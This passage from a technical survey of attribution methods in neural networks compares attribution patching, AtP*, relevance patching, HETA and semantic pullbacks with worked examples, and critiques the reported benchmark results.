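*AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) describes two situations in which attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, misses activations with a large effect.

The first is saturated attention. When nearly all the attention goes to one token, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient with respect to a query or key is close to zero, but a patch can still move the attention elsewhere. For the same reason, the derivative of the gated unit a·sigmoid(b) missed most of the fall in output when b moved from 5 to −5. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. For the gated unit, recomputing the gate and multiplying its change by a gives the exact change in output.

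The second failure is cancellation, which can occur when an activation affects the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects have opposite signs, the gradient may be close to zero, and a small error in either part can then be larger than their sum. AtP\* repeats the backward pass with the contribution of one layer blocked at a time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Despite these failures, Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attribution patching outperformed the other fast approximations they tried, and AtP\* improved on it.

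Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the whole backward pass instead. Jafari and colleagues (2025) keep the attribution patching formula and the number of passes, but replace the gradient with the coefficients of relevance propagation, which for the basic rules are the entries of the frozen Jacobian. Their main test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

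This is strong evidence that the gradient can fail almost completely where a modified backward pass works. But it comes from one type of activation in one model on one task, and a few activations with very large effects can determine a correlation. Kramár and colleagues also had a different goal, to avoid overlooking important activations, and a method can have a high overall correlation while still overlooking some. RelP doesn't solve the problem of saturated attention, because it treats attention weights as constants, which gives queries and keys no credit.

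### When the less accurate slope predicts better

The frozen Jacobian is less accurate than the ordinary one for small changes, but it did better in several of these tests. This can happen because accuracy near a point is little evidence of accuracy for large changes.

Normalization gives the clearest case. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.849, 1.131). The table shows the change in the first output coordinate.

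| New input | True change | Jacobian | Frozen Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 4) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| (0, 0) | −0.849 | 0 | −0.849 |
| (−3, −4) | −1.697 | 0 | −1.697 |

For the small change, the frozen Jacobian is wrong by more than half. For the other two changes, the frozen Jacobian is exact, while the Jacobian predicts no change. Slightly lengthening or shortening the vector doesn't affect the output, and the Jacobian extrapolates from this to a vector that shrinks to zero or reverses. The last row resembles patching in an activation from another prompt. If the old and new activations have the same length, the divisor is the same in both runs, so holding it constant introduces no error.

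Saturation has a similar effect in attention. Suppose a token's attention weight is sigmoid(s), where s is its score minus one other token's score. At s = 0, the weight is 0.5 and the slope is ¼. If an intervention raises s by 8, the linear approximation predicts that the weight rises by 2, to 2.5, although it cannot exceed 1. The true rise is just under 0.5. Holding the weight constant predicts no rise, so its error is about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for the linear approximation.

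In the example with the values 3 and 1, both effects of holding the weights constant are visible:

| Change | True effect | Jacobian | Frozen Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise x₁ by 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| set x₁ to zero | −2.03 | −3.27 | −2.64 |
| set x₂ to zero | −1.26 | −0.33 | −0.12 |

The frozen Jacobian is closer for the first removal but further off for the second. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output mainly by changing the query it supplies, and the frozen Jacobian omits that effect.

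Which map predicts better depends on where the intervention ends. For a single activation function, the secant slope is exact for a change to zero, because the secant line meets the function there, but it is not generally exact for other changes. For example, moving the input of GELU from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1.113, while the tangent predicts 1.083 and the secant predicts 0.841.

### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

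Adding curvature seems the natural correction when a first-order prediction fails. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score token i for a predicted token T as

Mᵢ(βSᵢ + γKLᵢ).

Mᵢ measures how much attention-weighted information flows from token i to the position of the prediction. Sᵢ estimates the total size of the entries in token i's block of the Hessian, using products of the Hessian with random vectors. KLᵢ is the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after masking the token. In the main experiments, β and γ are both 0.5.

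HETA's score differs from a second-order Taylor prediction because it omits the gradient, and Sᵢ doesn't depend on the sign of the curvature or the size of the change. The KL term is itself an intervention that requires one extra run per token, so HETA takes at least as much compute as leave-one-out. The two terms also have different units. Doubling the scale of the embeddings and halving the weights that multiply them would leave the model's outputs unchanged but divide the Hessian entries by four.

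Pramanik and colleagues motivate the method with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). The gradient is zero there, although raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. The Hessian is also zero there, because it measures only local curvature and the bend begins further away. A smooth activation helps only slightly. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), rises by 0.686 between z = −5 and z = 0, but the gradient at z = −5 predicts a rise of 0.033, and adding the second-order term raises the prediction to only 0.117.

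They also apply the Taylor remainder to several tokens masked together. They claim that if every eigenvalue of the Hessian has an absolute value of at least μ, the gradient's error is at least ½μ‖Δ‖², where Δ is the combined change in the embeddings. The claim fails when the eigenvalues have different signs. For example, the Hessian of the product ab has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but the gradient's prediction is exact if only a changes.

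The reported results are very good. On Soft-NC, a test that perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how the output distribution shifts, the paper gives these values for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

| Dataset | HETA | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| LongRA (distant word pairs) | 10.3 | 2.05 |
| TellMeWhy (reasons in stories) | 9.2 | 1.89 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 3.80 | 1.91 |

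The lead is similar in Phi-3-Medium and larger in LLaMA-3.1 70B. The nine other methods include Integrated Gradients and attention rollout but not leave-one-out, the obvious baseline for a score that contains a masking step. In an ablation, the KL term alone scored lower than the full method, so masking doesn't account for the whole advantage.

In a further test, Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage from a story to a scientific passage that answered a question, and measured the share of attribution on the scientific passage minus the share on the story. The shares add up to 1, so this difference can't exceed 1. But the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and from 3.35 to 3.78 for the next best method, so these numbers can't be the quantity it defines. Even with correct values, the test would compare scores with a judgement about where the evidence lies, not with an intervention.

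### Semantic Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, smooth the gates in the frozen Jacobian. A pullback is the row of this Jacobian for the output they want to explain. In the backward pass only, they replace a ReLU gate, which is 0 or 1, with the probability Φ(z/τ), where z is the unit's input and τ sets the amount of smoothing.

The reasoning is similar to SmoothGrad's. If z varies normally around its current value with standard deviation τ, the average gate is Φ(z/τ), which is 0.54 at z = 0.1 and τ = 1, as in the earlier ReLU example. Unlike SmoothGrad, the method needs only one backward pass, but it treats the units' variations as independent. It is also not exact, since multiplying the gate by z gives 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.054, while the unit's output is 0.1. For transformers, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalization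 factors constant, move the image a step along the resulting pullback, and compute a second pullback at the new point.

They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. One measure was infidelity, the average squared difference between the output change that a map predicts and the true change when patches of the image are replaced. Another was faithfulness correlation, which compares the sum of the scores in a group of pixels with the effect of replacing those pixels. For the image classifier ResNet50, the averages were:

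| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Pullback | 65.0 | 0.101 |
| Double Pullback | 64.1 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 597.7 | 0.015 |
| Gradient × input | 422.6 | −0.008 |

ResNet50 is a ReLU network, so its plain frozen Jacobian is the same as its ordinary Jacobian, and the improvement must come from the softer backward pass, not from freezing. The two Jacobians differ in PVT, an image transformer. For PVT, Satkiewicz and colleagues found that a second pullback gave the best infidelity and that softening the attention gave no further benefit.

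The correlation is still weak, at about 0.1, despite the ninefold fall in infidelity. The two measures diverge because infidelity, unlike correlation, depends on the scale of the map's values. Suppose replacing two patches lowers the output by 2 and 4. A map that predicts drops of 20 and 40 has a perfect correlation but an infidelity of 810, while a map that predicts zero for both has an infidelity of 10. Adding an all-zero map to the comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from smaller values.

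The measures also suit different kinds of attribution. Infidelity multiplies each score by the change in the pixel, so it suits sensitivities rather than gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which have already been multiplied by the input. Faithfulness correlation sums the scores without multiplying them, so it suits contributions and puts the gradient and the pullbacks at a disadvantage.

### One baseline in four studies

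All four studies by Liu, You, Pramanik, Satkiewicz and their colleagues use Integrated Gradients as a baseline, and its results vary widely. It is close to the best method for Qwen2.5 on IWSLT2017. In BERT, its correlation with leave-one-out is about zero, and on IMDB, removing the tokens it ranks lowest does more damage than removing those it ranks highest. On LongRA, its Soft-NC score is 1.87 for GPT-J, ahead of most other baselines, and 0.13 for LLaMA-3.1 70B.

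Some of this is due to the models and tasks, but the implementation also matters. Liu and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients using 20 points on a path from all-zero embeddings. They suspect that the points near zero distort the result because models tend to attend to the first token there, regardless of what it is. A new method's advantage over Integrated Gradients in one study therefore does not reliably predict its performance in another.

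None of these four studies compares the ordinary Jacobian with the frozen one in the same transformer on the same removals. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pramanik and colleagues test relevance propagation, and You and colleagues test neither the plain gradient nor gradient × input. The closest comparisons are RelP's comparison for activations and the earlier deletion tests by Yang and colleagues, in which freezing helped Integrated Gradients on sentiment but not on translation. A direct test would take little compute, since each map needs only one backward pass and both could share the same zeroed, masked and patched runs.
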